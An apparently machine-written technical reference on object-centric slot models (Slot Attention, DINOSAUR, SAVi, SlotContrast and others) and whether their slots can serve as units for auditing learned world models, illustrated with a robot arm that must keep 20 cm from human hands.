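# Object-centric slots as units for auditing learned world models

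## What is a slot, and why audit a world model object by object?

A world model is a learned model that predicts future states of an environment, often given an agent's actions. Engineers use one to test a movement before a machine makes it. The planner proposes an action, the world model predicts what would follow, and the planner keeps the action or looks for another. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models for robots and vehicles, allows the predicted state to consist of pixels, geometry, symbols, objects and more. In many systems the state is a latent, an internal vector in which the model encodes what it has observed.

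*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes a world model with two equations. An encoder φ maps the history h of observations and actions to a latent, z(t) = φ(h(t)). A dynamics model then gives the probability of the next latent given the current one and the chosen action a, p(z(t+1) | z(t), a(t)). Neither equation assigns a meaning to the individual numbers in z. Training determines what they encode, and nobody labels them afterwards.

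Object-centric models divide the latent representation into a fixed-size set of slots, each a vector intended to represent one object or the background. People write safety rules about objects (a person, a vehicle, a tool), so a slot seems like the natural thing to attach a rule to. Whether this works depends on how well slots match objects in practice.

### A gripper, a bench and a hand

Suppose a robot arm shares a workbench with a person. An overhead camera covers the bench, the arm moves parts into a tray, and the person occasionally reaches in. The gripper must stay at least 20 cm from any hand while it is moving.

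A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, in a form a computer can check. Writing the bench rule as a specification requires the gripper's position, its speed, and the position of every hand. The gripper must be at least 0.20 m from every hand whenever its speed is above zero. Given those quantities, the check is a few lines of code.

Now suppose the arm relies on a scene-level world model, whose latent state is 300 numbers per camera frame with no division by object. Probably none of those numbers represents the hand on its own. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao, et al., 2025) attributes this difficulty to the distributed representations that deep learning benefits from, in which a network encodes each feature partly in several latent variables. The hand's position may well be in the vector, mixed with information about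 the lighting and the tray.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this kind. The model encodes each frame as one embedding. Its training loss combines the error in predicting the next embedding with a regulariser that stops all embeddings from collapsing into one. To plan, the system searches for the actions whose predicted final embedding is closest to the embedding of a goal image. This procedure has no input for specifying an object, such as a hand, or a distance, such as 20 cm.

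An engineer can train a probe, a small function that reads a physical quantity off the latent, and Maes and colleagues report that probing recovers meaningful physical structure from theirs. If the bench always held exactly one hand, a good probe might be enough to apply the rule. But the rule covers "any hand", and the number of hands varies. There are none for most of the morning, then usually two, and four when a colleague leans in. A probe that outputs "the position of the hand" has no correct answer for an empty bench or for four hands. Someone could instead train a probe for the distance to the nearest hand, which avoids the counting problem, but then the probe's training labels contain part of the rule, and a new rule about screwdrivers needs a new probe.

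The same difficulty affects the formal definition that Peper and colleagues propose. They count a world model as physically interpretable if a map ν takes its latent to the k variables that fully describe the environment, and if predicting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then applying the true physics: ν(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(ν(z)). This condition is clean, but it assumes a fixed k, and the number of variables changes on a bench where hands come and go. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) pursues a related aim without slots. It uses weak supervision to tie latents to physical variables in CartPole, Lunar Lander and DonkeyCar, which are small control tasks with few enough variables for an engineer to list in advance.

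### Training the rule into a classifier

Some roboticists who enforce safety using a scene-level latent learn what counts as failure from labeled data instead of writing a rule for it. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a binary classifier learns from failure labels on the training recordings, and the failure set is every latent it scores at or below zero. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this approach to a physical robot. Its classifier is a two-layer network trained on image features, and people marked by hand which images violate the constraint. When a human operator pulled a bag of Skittles up too sharply by its closed end, the filter overrode the movement before the Skittles spilled.

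Training a classifier on labels seems the right method for spilling, which hardly anyone could define in a formula. But it has drawbacks for the bench. The 20 cm limit appears nowhere in the classifier, so an inspector cannot read it there, and raising it to 30 cm requires new labels and another training run.

A deeper problem is what information the latent keeps. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) define the fiber of a latent value as the set of real states that an encoder maps to it. A filter that reads only the latent and the action must make the same decision about a given action for every state in a fiber. The paper builds on an earlier quantity, the fiber defect, which measures how far safety can fall from a reference state in the fiber to any other reachable state in it.

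In the bench example, let safety be the distance to the nearest hand minus 20 cm, and suppose the encoder gives the same latent to a scene with the hand at 30 cm and a scene with the hand at 12 cm. With the first scene as the reference, safety falls from +10 to −8 cm, a defect of 18 cm. A certificate for the reference scene would cover both scenes only if the reference hand were at least 38 cm away. It is at 30 cm, so the filter has to refuse the movement in both scenes, even though the first is safe. As Mootz and colleagues point out, a better classifier does not help, because it receives identical inputs for the two scenes. A second encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but only if the camera captured it.

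All of this applies to slots too, since a slot is also a latent. Dividing the vector by object might give an auditor a known place to look for a hand behind a box, but it adds no information about the hand.

### From object files to slots

The idea of one record per object comes from cognitive psychology, where an object file is a temporary record that holds an object's features together as the object moves or changes. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the comparison for neural networks. Its slots compete for parts of the image, and they are "akin to object files" in that they all share one format and any slot can hold any object. The 2020 method handled single still images, so the comparison did not cover persistence over time, which had to come from other work. For example, SlotFormer, a system that Wang and colleagues describe,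 predicts the future states of learned object slots across a video clip.

Because all slots share one format, no slot is reserved for a particular kind of object. Slot 4 may hold a hand in one scene and a mug in the next, so anyone inspecting the model needs a readout, a function that maps a slot to a human concept such as class, position or speed.

With readouts in place, the bench rule is easy to state: it finds the slot that reads as the gripper and all slots that read as hands, then compares positions pair by pair. If a third hand appears, it fills another slot, provided one is free, and the rule doesn't change. *World Models* (2026), a survey that writes the state as such a set of slots, says object-centric models are more interpretable and cope better with new combinations of objects. It also lists two drawbacks. Modelling every pairwise interaction among N objects takes on the order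 of N² computations, and the approach assumes that the environment divides cleanly into discrete things.

The specification has to define what counts as one object. A hand could be an object or part of a person, and a gripper holding a screwdriver could be one object or two. A slot that holds a whole person is right for a rule about people but wrong for a rule about hands. Wang and colleagues also caution that a slot's index is not a position in the scene, so a rule about distance has to get locations some other way.

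### Where an unreadable latent blocks a safety proof

The strongest proposed use for a readable world model is mathematical proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical system, since testers may miss failures and conditions may change after deployment. They propose combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier instead. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, at best a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

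Those last words limit how much the proof guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that a policy proven safe over n steps is safe in the real world. For the bench, an error rate of one in a thousand per step lowers that bound to about 37% after a thousand steps, or 100 seconds at ten steps a second.

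The unreadable latent causes a problem earlier, when the specification has to be expressed in terms of the world model. The proposal requires the model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification, and calls for the relevant parts to be auditable or open to monitoring while the system runs. A latent of 300 unlabelled numbers may contain plenty of detail without having any identifiable part that the word "hand" could refer to. A verifier could correctly prove that the latent never enters some region without anyone being able to tell whether that region has to do with hands.

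Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. They put a trained black-box simulator at level 1 of 5 for world models. For specifications, they put a rule written in logic that uses neural components to link certain human concepts to physical states at level 4 of 7. The bench rule over slots seems to belong at that level, because a person writes the distance limit and a network learns the meaning of "hand". Slots alone would not obviously raise the world model above level 1, because a model divided into slots can still be a black box.

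Objects can also get into a world model without slots. In the proposal's driving example, the world model contains formal models of the agents and objects in the scene, with their attributes, and engineers can write some of those by hand. That may be the better choice for a single bench with a fixed camera. Slots are worth considering when the environment is too varied to model by hand and the objects have to be extracted from video. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can formalise the safety of a whole vehicle even when they cannot formalise correct object detection. Engineers can therefore state a safety rule without certifying perception, but checking a predicted hand movement against that rule in a learned model still requires reading the predicted hand from the latent.

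As of 2026, the best-documented attempt to build the proposal is the Safeguarded AI programme, which has moved away from robotics in human environments. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the programme with £59m, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were gaining the needed skills so quickly that a dedicated machine-learning team had lost much of its value. The revised plan by his successor, Ammann, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18m from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and proof, and puts cybersecurity first. "Robotics in human environments" now appears only as one line in an appendix of possible applications.

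Ammann expects that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. For slots on the bench, the assumption to audit is that whatever the model treats as a hand is a hand.

### Four requirements for a unit of audit

In an audit, someone other than the builder checks whether a system meets its specification and produces evidence that a third person can recheck. A slot can serve as the unit of an audit, meaning the thing each clause of the specification applies to, only if four conditions hold. These conditions are this reference's own analysis, not a published standard, and are tested in later sections.

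1. Each slot holds one object, and each object has one slot.
2. The same slot stays with the same object over time.
3. The attributes named in the rule can be read from the slot.
4. The model's predictions keep the first three conditions true.

The bench example shows what goes wrong without each of them. Suppose one slot holds both a hand 15 cm from the gripper and a mug 45 cm away in the same direction. A readout that returns the middle of the slot's contents gives 30 cm, so the check passes while the arm is breaking the rule. If the hand is instead spread over two slots, the class readout may miss both fragments because neither looks enough like a hand. A hand with no slot is never checked. Spare slots do no harm as long as they read as empty or as background.

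If the class readout runs afresh on every frame, distances stay correct even when the gripper and the mug swap slots. The auditor also needs the gripper's speed, because the rule applies only when the gripper is moving, and a swap can make that speed wrong. If two motionless objects 40 cm apart swap slots between frames a tenth of a second apart, an auditor who computes speed from the change in a slot's position will get 4 m/s. A swap causes a worse error if the auditor identified the gripper's slot only once, at the start of the shift, because the auditor is then checking the mug.

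Each attribute read from a slot needs a stated maximum error, in the same units as the rule being checked. If the position readouts for a gripper and a hand can each be off by 3 cm, the system has to enforce a distance of 26 cm to guarantee 20 cm. That 6 cm margin is too small if a readout is occasionally wrong by half a metre, even if it is accurate on average.

The arm chooses its movements by what the model expects to happen next, so a slot must also be accurate in the model's predictions. The condition from Peper and colleagues applies almost unchanged: the position read from a predicted slot should match, within the stated error, the result of applying the true motion to the position read from the present slot. Learned models drift away from this condition. Maes and colleagues note that prediction errors accumulate as a model takes its own output as input, so they carry out only the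 first few planned actions before planning again. If the slot represents the hand correctly in the current frame but blurs it into the tray eight predicted steps later, when the gripper would arrive, the planner can't steer the gripper away from the hand.

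## How does slot attention divide an image into objects?

Slot Attention (Locatello et al., 2020) is the best-known method for computing slots, and most object-centric models of real photographs build on it. It takes N feature vectors that describe an image and returns K slots. The procedure is close to clustering. In each round, it calculates what share of each feature goes to each slot, then moves each slot towards the features it received. No step refers to objects, so training has to make the clusters match objects such as hands and mugs.

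### One round, step by step

A convolutional network first computes the features by passing small learned filters over the image. For the 128 × 128 pixel scenes in the 2020 experiments, it produces one feature vector per pixel, so N is 16,384. Slot Attention treats these vectors as an unordered set, so the network adds a position embedding to each one to preserve its location. This embedding encodes the distances to the image's four borders.

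The slots start as random noise. The module draws K vectors independently from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the model learns in training. Then it computes a score for every pair of feature i and slot j. Two learned linear maps, k and q, bring features and slots to a common dimension D, and the score is a scaled dot product:

M(i,j) = k(input i) · q(slot j) / √D

A softmax over the slots turns the scores of each feature into shares:

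A(i,j) = exp M(i,j) / Σ_l exp M(i,l)

The sum in the denominator runs over all slots l, so the shares of one feature add up to 1. Researchers call this competition, because one slot's share of a feature can grow only if another slot's share shrinks. In ordinary attention the softmax runs over the inputs, so a slot's weights do not depend on the other slots. Locatello and colleagues tested that version, and it performed significantly worse.

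The next step rescales each slot's shares so that they add up to 1 over the features, and uses them to take a weighted mean. Here v is a third learned linear map:

W(i,j) = A(i,j) / Σ_n A(n,j)

u(j) = Σ_i W(i,j) · v(input i)

Finally, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of an old state to keep, combines u(j) with the slot's previous vector. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network, then adds a correction. Every slot goes through the same GRU and MLP. The new slots enter the next round, and the model runs three rounds in training.

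Suppose the bench camera sees three patches in a row. Patch 1 shows a hand, patch 3 shows a mug, and patch 2 lies on the boundary between them. There are two slots, and the random start happens to give these scores:

| Patch | Score for slot 1 | Score for slot 2 | Slot 1's share | Slot 1's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hand) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 2 (boundary) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 (mug) | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

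Slot 1's shares add up to 1.5, so we divide each by 1.5 to get the weights. Slot 2 has the same weights in reverse order. Suppose v outputs only each patch's position, and the three patches are at 0, 10 and 20 cm. Slot 1 would then receive an update of 4.9 cm and slot 2 an update of 15.1 cm. These updates pull the two slots, which began as noise, towards opposite ends of the row.

If the next round doubles all the scores, slot 1's share of the hand rises to 0.98 and its update moves to 3.6 cm. The boundary patch stays evenly divided however large the scores grow, because its two scores are equal. The survey *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) lists such soft assignments as a known weakness of slot attention, because they can leave one object spread over several slots.

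After rescaling, the weights also no longer show how much of the image belongs to a slot. A slot with shares of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 ends up with weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, so its update is as large as any other slot's. To tell whether a slot is empty, an auditor therefore has to look at the shares or at the masks described below. Slot attention uses the weighted mean because it made training more stable than a weighted sum.

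Slot Attention closely resembles soft k-means, an older clustering algorithm in which every data point belongs partly to every cluster. Soft k-means alternates between computing those memberships and moving each cluster centre to the weighted mean of its points. In Slot Attention, slots take the place of the centres, and the method adds learned projections, which determine what counts as similar, and a learned update. When Locatello and colleagues removed these additions, the foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) on CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, fell from 98.8 to 75.5. FG-ARI measures how well the slots' grouping of object pixels agrees with the true grouping, with 0 as the level of chance and 100 as a perfect match. Clustering alone therefore accounts for much of the result, and training accounts for the rest.

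### What the training rewards

The learning signal comes from a decoder, which has to redraw the image from the slots and nothing else. It copies a slot's vector onto every cell of a grid, adds position embeddings, and passes the grid through a convolutional network that all slots share. For each slot j this produces a complete colour image x̂(j) and one extra number per pixel. A softmax over the slots converts the extra numbers into masks m(j), which add up to 1 at every pixel. A slot's mask is the image region it accounts for. The reconstruction is the sum of the slot images, weighted by the masks:

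x̂ = Σ_j m(j) · x̂(j)

The loss is the mean squared difference between the colours in x̂ and those in the real image. It contains no labels, no object count, and no term that rewards assigning one object to each slot. Locatello and colleagues list as a limitation that the method "does not know about objects per-se" and depends on the training task to make slots specialise.

When slot attention divides an image into objects, it does so because each slot is small. In these experiments a slot holds 64 numbers, and the decoder draws each slot's image without seeing the other slots. A red cylinder fits into 64 numbers fairly easily, but half a cylinder together with a third of the floor and part of another object probably does not.

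Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019) had tested this idea a year earlier in *MONet*. They trained one network under three conditions to reconstruct rendered images of a room with one to three objects in view. In the first, the network reconstructed the whole scene in a single pass. In the second, it received the true outline of each wall, floor and object and reconstructed them in separate passes. In the third, a control, it received outlines from some other scene. Reconstruction error was clearly lower with the true outlines than with the single pass, and highest with the wrong outlines.

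So dividing an image along object boundaries helps reconstruction, at least in simple rooms. But the experiment compared true outlines only with wrong outlines and with none. It did not test cutting each object in half, and such splitting can also improve reconstruction, as a later section explains.

### MONet and IODINE

MONet separates the image into regions one at a time. It keeps a map s of how much of each pixel remains unexplained, starting at 1 everywhere. At step k, an attention network assigns a fraction α of what remains to the current slot, so the mask is m(k) = s(k−1) · α and the new remainder is s(k) = s(k−1) · (1 − α). The last slot gets whatever is left. A shared autoencoder then compresses each region into a slot. *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues, 2019) describes IODINE, which starts with a guess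 for all slots at once. It decodes the guess, compares the result with the image, and uses the errors to refine every slot. The two models generate images in the same way and differ only in how they infer the slots, according to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020).

Both models tended to include an object's shadow in its slot. This doesn't make reconstruction worse, but on the bench it would shift the centre of the hand's mask towards the shadow.

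Slot Attention improved on IODINE mainly by needing less memory and training time. IODINE decodes an image in every round of refinement, while Slot Attention refines its slots using the image features and decodes only once, at the end. On one 16 GB GPU, Locatello and colleagues could train Slot Attention on 64 images at a time, compared with 4 for IODINE. With eight GPUs, training took about 24 hours, compared with about seven days for IODINE.

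### Why slot 3 has no fixed meaning

The equations above treat all slots alike, and Locatello and colleagues prove a proposition about it. Let π_i reorder the inputs and π_s reorder the starting slots. Then:

SlotAttention(π_i · inputs, π_s · slots) = π_s · SlotAttention(inputs, slots)

Reordering the inputs does not change the finished slots, a property called permutation invariance. Reordering the starting slots only reorders the finished slots in the same way, which is called permutation equivariance. Both properties hold because every step either applies the same function to each slot separately or takes a sum, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

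Slot attention draws all its starting slots from the same distribution, so every numbering is equally likely. If the model has seven slots and exactly one of them captures the hand, that slot is number 3 in one run out of seven on average. A rule therefore can't identify the hand by naming slot 3. Fixing the random seed makes a run on the same image repeatable, but the hand may still end up in a different slot in the next image.

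A designer could break the symmetry by learning a separate starting distribution for each slot. Locatello and colleagues found that this helped slightly when they trained with labels and hurt when they trained without them. It also rules out adding slots later without retraining. The random draw is needed because, if two slots started from identical vectors, the symmetry would keep them identical through every round and neither could specialise.

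The starting draw can affect how pixels are grouped as well as how the slots are numbered. Locatello and colleagues found that, for some starting draws, extra rounds continued to improve the grouping. Two runs on the same image may therefore group its pixels differently. An auditor can check for this by repeating the run with several draws, matching the slots whose masks overlap most across runs, and counting the pixels whose assigned slots don't match.

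Training adds further randomness. *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) trained the same Slot Attention model from different random seeds. In one trial the slots picked out distinct objects, while in another they mixed objects with background, so evidence about one trained model may not apply to a retrained copy. FG-ARI doesn't detect mixing with the background because it leaves out background pixels. A hand slot that also covers half the bench could score perfectly as long as it contains no other object. Kim and colleagues therefore relied on measures that include the background.

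### Results on synthetic scenes

The 2020 experiments used three artificial datasets. CLEVR6 contains the rendered solids mentioned above, Multi-dSprites contains flat coloured shapes that may overlap, and each Tetrominoes image contains three block figures. Locatello and colleagues trained five copies of the model per dataset and scored the decoder's masks on 320 images. Their baseline, Slot MLP, replaced the attention module with a plain network that outputs the slots in a fixed order.

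| FG-ARI | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| Slot MLP | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The 99.5 excludes one of the five copies, which had cut the images into stripes. Its reconstruction error on the training images was much higher than the others', so an engineer could have spotted the failure without labels. A model trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects still did well on scenes of up to ten when the testers gave it eleven slots.

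Slot attention also used cues other than colour. A model trained on greyscale CLEVR6 scored 98.5. The score was 69.4 on white shapes against a black background, which have no shading either.

In another experiment, the model learned from labels to report each object's shape, colour, material, size and position, which is closer to what the bench rule needs. It was scored by average precision, which counts a prediction as correct only if all the categories match and the position is within a set distance. The model told objects apart almost perfectly, scoring 94.3 out of 100 with no limit on distance, but located them rather poorly. In scenes six units wide, the score fell to 56.0 with a limit of half a unit and to 10.8 with a quarter of a unit, which would be 5 cm on a bench 1.2 m wide. These scores are not an upper limit, because the image network was small and giving position more weight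 in the loss improved the scores at tight distances.

### DINOSAUR and real photographs

Slot Attention did not work on ordinary photographs. Locatello and colleagues had expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on MOVi-C, a synthetic dataset that places scans of real household objects in front of photographic backgrounds. Slot Attention scored an FG-ARI of 43.8, the same as cutting every image into regular blocks without looking at its contents.

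One proposed explanation for why slot attention struggles to separate objects in photographs is that it is trained to reconstruct pixels. A model can lower its pixel error quickly by matching colours, but colour is a poor guide to objects in a photograph. A hand has skin, a sleeve, perhaps a ring, and a dark side. Using one slot for the whole hand does little to reduce the error when its parts look so different.

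The DINOSAUR model keeps the slot module almost unchanged but trains the decoder to reproduce image features instead of pixels. A vision transformer first cuts the photograph into square patches and computes a feature vector for each. This network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, with DINO, a method that uses no human labels, and its weights stay frozen. The loss becomes ‖y − h‖², where y is the decoder's output and h is the patch features. DINO features are fairly uniform within an object, so a person's sleeve and skin differ less in these features than in colour, and grouping by object becomes the efficient way to compress the image.

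Two control experiments by Seitzer and colleagues support this account, showing that the reconstruction target made the difference and that good input features were neither sufficient nor necessary. When they kept the pretrained network as the encoder but went back to reconstructing pixels, the masks turned into stripes. When they kept the feature target but trained an ordinary encoder from scratch, the model did about as well as before, scoring 40.9 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, compared with 40.5 for the pretrained encoder.

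The scores below are FG-ARI and mean best overlap (mBO). mBO is the average, over all true objects, of the overlap between each object and the slot mask that best matches it, where overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. PASCAL VOC is another photo collection, with many images of a single large object, and KITTI contains street scenes filmed from a car.

| Dataset | Decoder | FG-ARI | mBO |
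|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C (synthetic) | MLP | 68.6 | 39.1 |
| PASCAL VOC | Transformer | 24.8 | 44.0 |
| COCO | Transformer | 34.1 | 31.6 |
| COCO | MLP | 40.5 | 27.7 |
| KITTI | MLP | 70.3 | 19.4 |

This was an advance in 2022, since earlier models of this type had found nothing useful in such photographs. It still falls far short of the one-to-one match between slots and objects that an audit needs. On COCO, Seitzer and colleagues also counted an object as located if a box around some slot's mask overlapped the object's own box by at least 50%. The Transformer version located at least one object in 67% of images, but on average only 31% of the objects in an image. The 31% figure matters more for a rule about any hand.

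The two measures diverged widely on KITTI. The model captured the large cars in the foreground, which contain most of the object pixels and so dominate FG-ARI. But it grouped the many small objects in the distance, which would include a person far down the street, with houses. mBO counts every object equally, so it was only 19.4.

The decoder changes what a slot represents. The MLP decoder decodes each slot separately, much as in the 2020 model, and tends to keep individual objects apart. The Transformer decoder produces the features one at a time, using all the slots for each one, and tends to put related objects into one slot. This would be a serious fault for the bench rule, since two hands could end up in the same slot. The Transformer scores higher on mBO because its masks fit their regions more tightly.

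Researchers also have to choose the number of slots. DINOSAUR groups related objects together when it has few slots and splits objects into parts when it has many. Any fixed number suits only scenes of average complexity.

The masks are also coarse. With 16-pixel patches, DINOSAUR's masks for photographs are 14 × 14 cells before software enlarges them to the size of the image. If the image covers a square bench 1.4 m wide, each cell is 10 cm across, half the distance the rule is supposed to protect.

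Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning*, improved on this by raising the grid to 37 × 37 cells, each covering about 4 cm of the same bench. They also trained the encoder along with the slots, using a frozen copy of the encoder to supply the target. The 2022 attempt to do so had failed because the encoder's output was its own target and the features collapsed. With the frozen target, even a vision transformer that started from random weights reached an FG-ARI of 42.3, which is further evidence that the target matters most.

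When Didolkar and colleagues trained DINOSAUR on increasingly large subsets of COCO, its score on COCO levelled off at around 8,000 images. They had to set the number of slots by hand for each dataset.

### Attention masks as explanations

A slot's mask fitting neatly over a hand is not enough to show that the slot describes that hand. Locatello and colleagues recommend inspecting the attention masks to see whether slots have specialised in unwanted ways, and they call the masks a possible step towards more transparent predictions. But they add that more work is needed to establish how well attention coefficients explain the whole network's predictions, especially if people cannot interpret the input features.

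The main problem is that the attention mask shows which feature vectors went into a slot, but each vector may contain information from elsewhere in the image. In the 2020 model for CLEVR6, each feature vector draws on a 17 × 17 pixel square through four layers of 5 × 5 filters. In a vision transformer, every patch exchanges information with every other patch. A slot whose mask covers only the hand could therefore still carry information about the mug, and a readout could learn to rely on that information.

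A slot's mask can come from the attention shares A(i,j) or from the decoder's m(j). The two can differ because the decoder learns its masks separately. DINOSAUR's Transformer decoder has no m(j), so Seitzer and colleagues compared the slot module's attention with the decoder's attention over the slots, and used the decoder's because it scored better. Auditors should state which mask they rely on. They can also test the mask by painting over everything outside the hand's region and checking whether the position read from the slot changes.

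## How does a world model follow and predict slots over time?

If we run Slot Attention separately on each frame of a video, the hand may land in slot 3, then slot 5, then slot 1. A world model therefore needs a tracker that keeps the hand in one slot across frames. It also needs a transition function that predicts the next slots before the camera records the next frame. The bench rule uses the tracker to get the gripper's speed and the transition function to check planned movements.

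### Starting each frame from the last one

SAVi (Slot Attention for Video), the method of *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (2021), replaces the random starting slots with slots carried over from the previous frame. Let h(t) be the image features of frame t, S(t) its finished slots and P(t) its starting slots:

S(t) = SlotAttention(h(t), starting from P(t))

P(t+1) = Predictor(S(t))

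In the correction step, slot attention adjusts the starting slots to fit the new frame. In the prediction step, a small network uses the corrected slots to predict the starting slots for the next frame. This network can also model interactions between slots.

A hand usually stays in the same slot because little changes between frames. At ten frames a second, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 5 cm between frames and looks much the same. The hand's slot from the previous frame still scores higher on the hand's patches than any other slot, so it receives most of them.

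The equations don't tie the slot to the hand once the hand disappears behind a box. Even a nearly empty slot gets a full-size update, so the hand slot is pulled towards whichever patches it weakly captured. The network can learn to discount such updates, but nothing forces it to. An identity swap occurs if the slot drifts onto the box and a different slot picks up the hand when the hand reappears.

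SAVi also needs starting slots for the first frame. It can sample them at random, learn them, or compute them from hints such as bounding boxes, centre coordinates or segmentation masks for the objects of interest. A small network turns each bounding box into a slot, and spare slots receive a placeholder value of −1. An inspector who draws a box around the gripper in the first frame knows which slot held it at the start of the shift. But the hints cover only that frame, so if a hand reaches in ten minutes later, a spare slot has to represent it without a hint.

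*SAVi++* (2022) keeps this design and extends it towards real-world video, with an improved encoder and augmented training frames.

### VideoSAUR and the matching problem

VideoSAUR, from *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (2023), builds on pretrained DINO features, as DINOSAUR does for photographs, and adds motion to the training target. For each patch, the decoder must use the slots to predict a map of how similar the patch's features are to those of every patch in a later frame. Patches on a moving hand tend to match the same region of the later frame, so their maps look alike and a single slot can account for them. Patches on the stationary bench beneath the hand have different maps. The tests used both synthetic MOVi videos and real clips from YouTube-VIS 2021.

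This target rewards grouping by motion but has no term that keeps each object in the same slot over time. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), a study of slot quality in planning, notes that VideoSAUR doesn't explicitly keep slot identities constant. Users may have to recover them afterwards with Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total distance.

Suppose two similar hands are at 10 cm and 30 cm along the bench, and a tenth of a second later they have crossed to 26 cm and 14 cm. The correct pairing has a total distance of 32 cm. The wrong pairing, 10 with 14 and 30 with 26, totals only 8 cm, so an algorithm that compares positions alone chooses it. Slot vectors also contain appearance, which would help distinguish the hands if one wore a glove. The swap doesn't affect the bench rule, which covers any hand, but it would affect a rule about how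 fast a particular hand is approaching.

Matching is common even in systems that carry slots forward. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) uses SAVi but still matches predicted slots to the slots of a goal image, because their order may differ. If both sets have four slots, the algorithm always returns four pairs, even when one slot represents a hand that has left the scene. An auditor therefore needs to set a maximum distance and discard any pair that exceeds it.

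### SlotContrast's loss

SlotContrast, from *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024), puts identity into the training itself. It pulls each slot's vector towards the same slot's vector in the next frame and pushes it away from the vectors of the other slots. In the standard form of a contrastive loss, the term for slot i is:

loss(i) = −log [ exp(sim(s_i(t−1), s_i(t)) / τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(s_i(t−1), s_k(t)) / τ) ]

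Here sim measures the similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and the sum runs over all slots k in the next frame. With two slots and τ = 0.1, the loss is about 0.02 if the hand slot has a similarity of 0.9 to its own successor and 0.5 to the mug slot's successor. If the slots swap contents, the two similarities change places and the loss rises to about 4. Training therefore favours models that rarely swap slot contents on the training videos.

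The loss does not guarantee that each slot will keep following the same object in a new video. A trained model no longer computes the loss when it runs, and slots can occasionally swap objects even if the average loss over the training set is low. An auditor could compute the similarities used in the loss while the system runs and treat a sudden drop as a warning. But the loss compares neighbouring frames, so it helps little when a hand stays behind a box for two seconds.

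The loss also does not require a slot to hold exactly one object. A slot that contains both the hand and the mug in every frame is consistent, and so is a slot that always contains half a hand. SlotContrast addresses the second of the four audit requirements (the same slot stays with the same object), while the first (one slot per object) depends on the rest of the training.

The loss also partly conflicts with reading positions from slots. It rewards a slot for staying the same from one frame to the next, but a slot that encodes the hand's position has to change as the hand moves. The conflict is only partial because a slot only has to resemble its own successor more than it resembles the other slots. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, SlotContrast separates a pushing agent, a T-shaped block and the background into consistent slots in Push-T, a simulated task with few objects and a plain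 background.

### Predicting the next slots

SAVi's predictor only has to get close, since the next frame corrects it a moment later. When a planner tests a movement that takes eight steps, there are no frames to correct it, and the model has to apply its transition function eight times to its own output. The basic form is:

S(t+1) = f(S(t), a(t))

where S(t) is the set of slots and a(t) is the action. Most versions also give f several earlier frames because, as Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, point out, a single observation doesn't reveal velocity. Like slot attention, f should be permutation equivariant.

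If f treated each slot separately, the predicted mug would stay where it was when the gripper pushed it, because the mug's slot holds no information about the gripper. A graph network supplies that information by computing a message for every pair of slots:

m_i = Σ_(j≠i) edge(s_i, s_j)

s_i(t+1) = s_i(t) + node(s_i(t), a(t), m_i)

The functions edge and node are small networks that all slots share. C-SWM (2020), an early object-centric world model, predicts its objects' states this way. Nam and colleagues criticise C-SWM for relying on a fixed relational graph, which limits how well it adapts when different objects interact at different times.

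A transformer replaces the fixed links with attention between slots. Slot i receives information from slot j with a weight that depends on the contents of both, so the gripper can affect the mug's prediction strongly when they touch and hardly at all when they are far apart. SlotFormer (2023) uses a transformer to predict the next set of slots from those of past frames, then adds the prediction to the input and repeats. A later predictor, OCVP, separates temporal attention, which covers only a slot's own past, from relational attention, which covers the other slots in the same frame.

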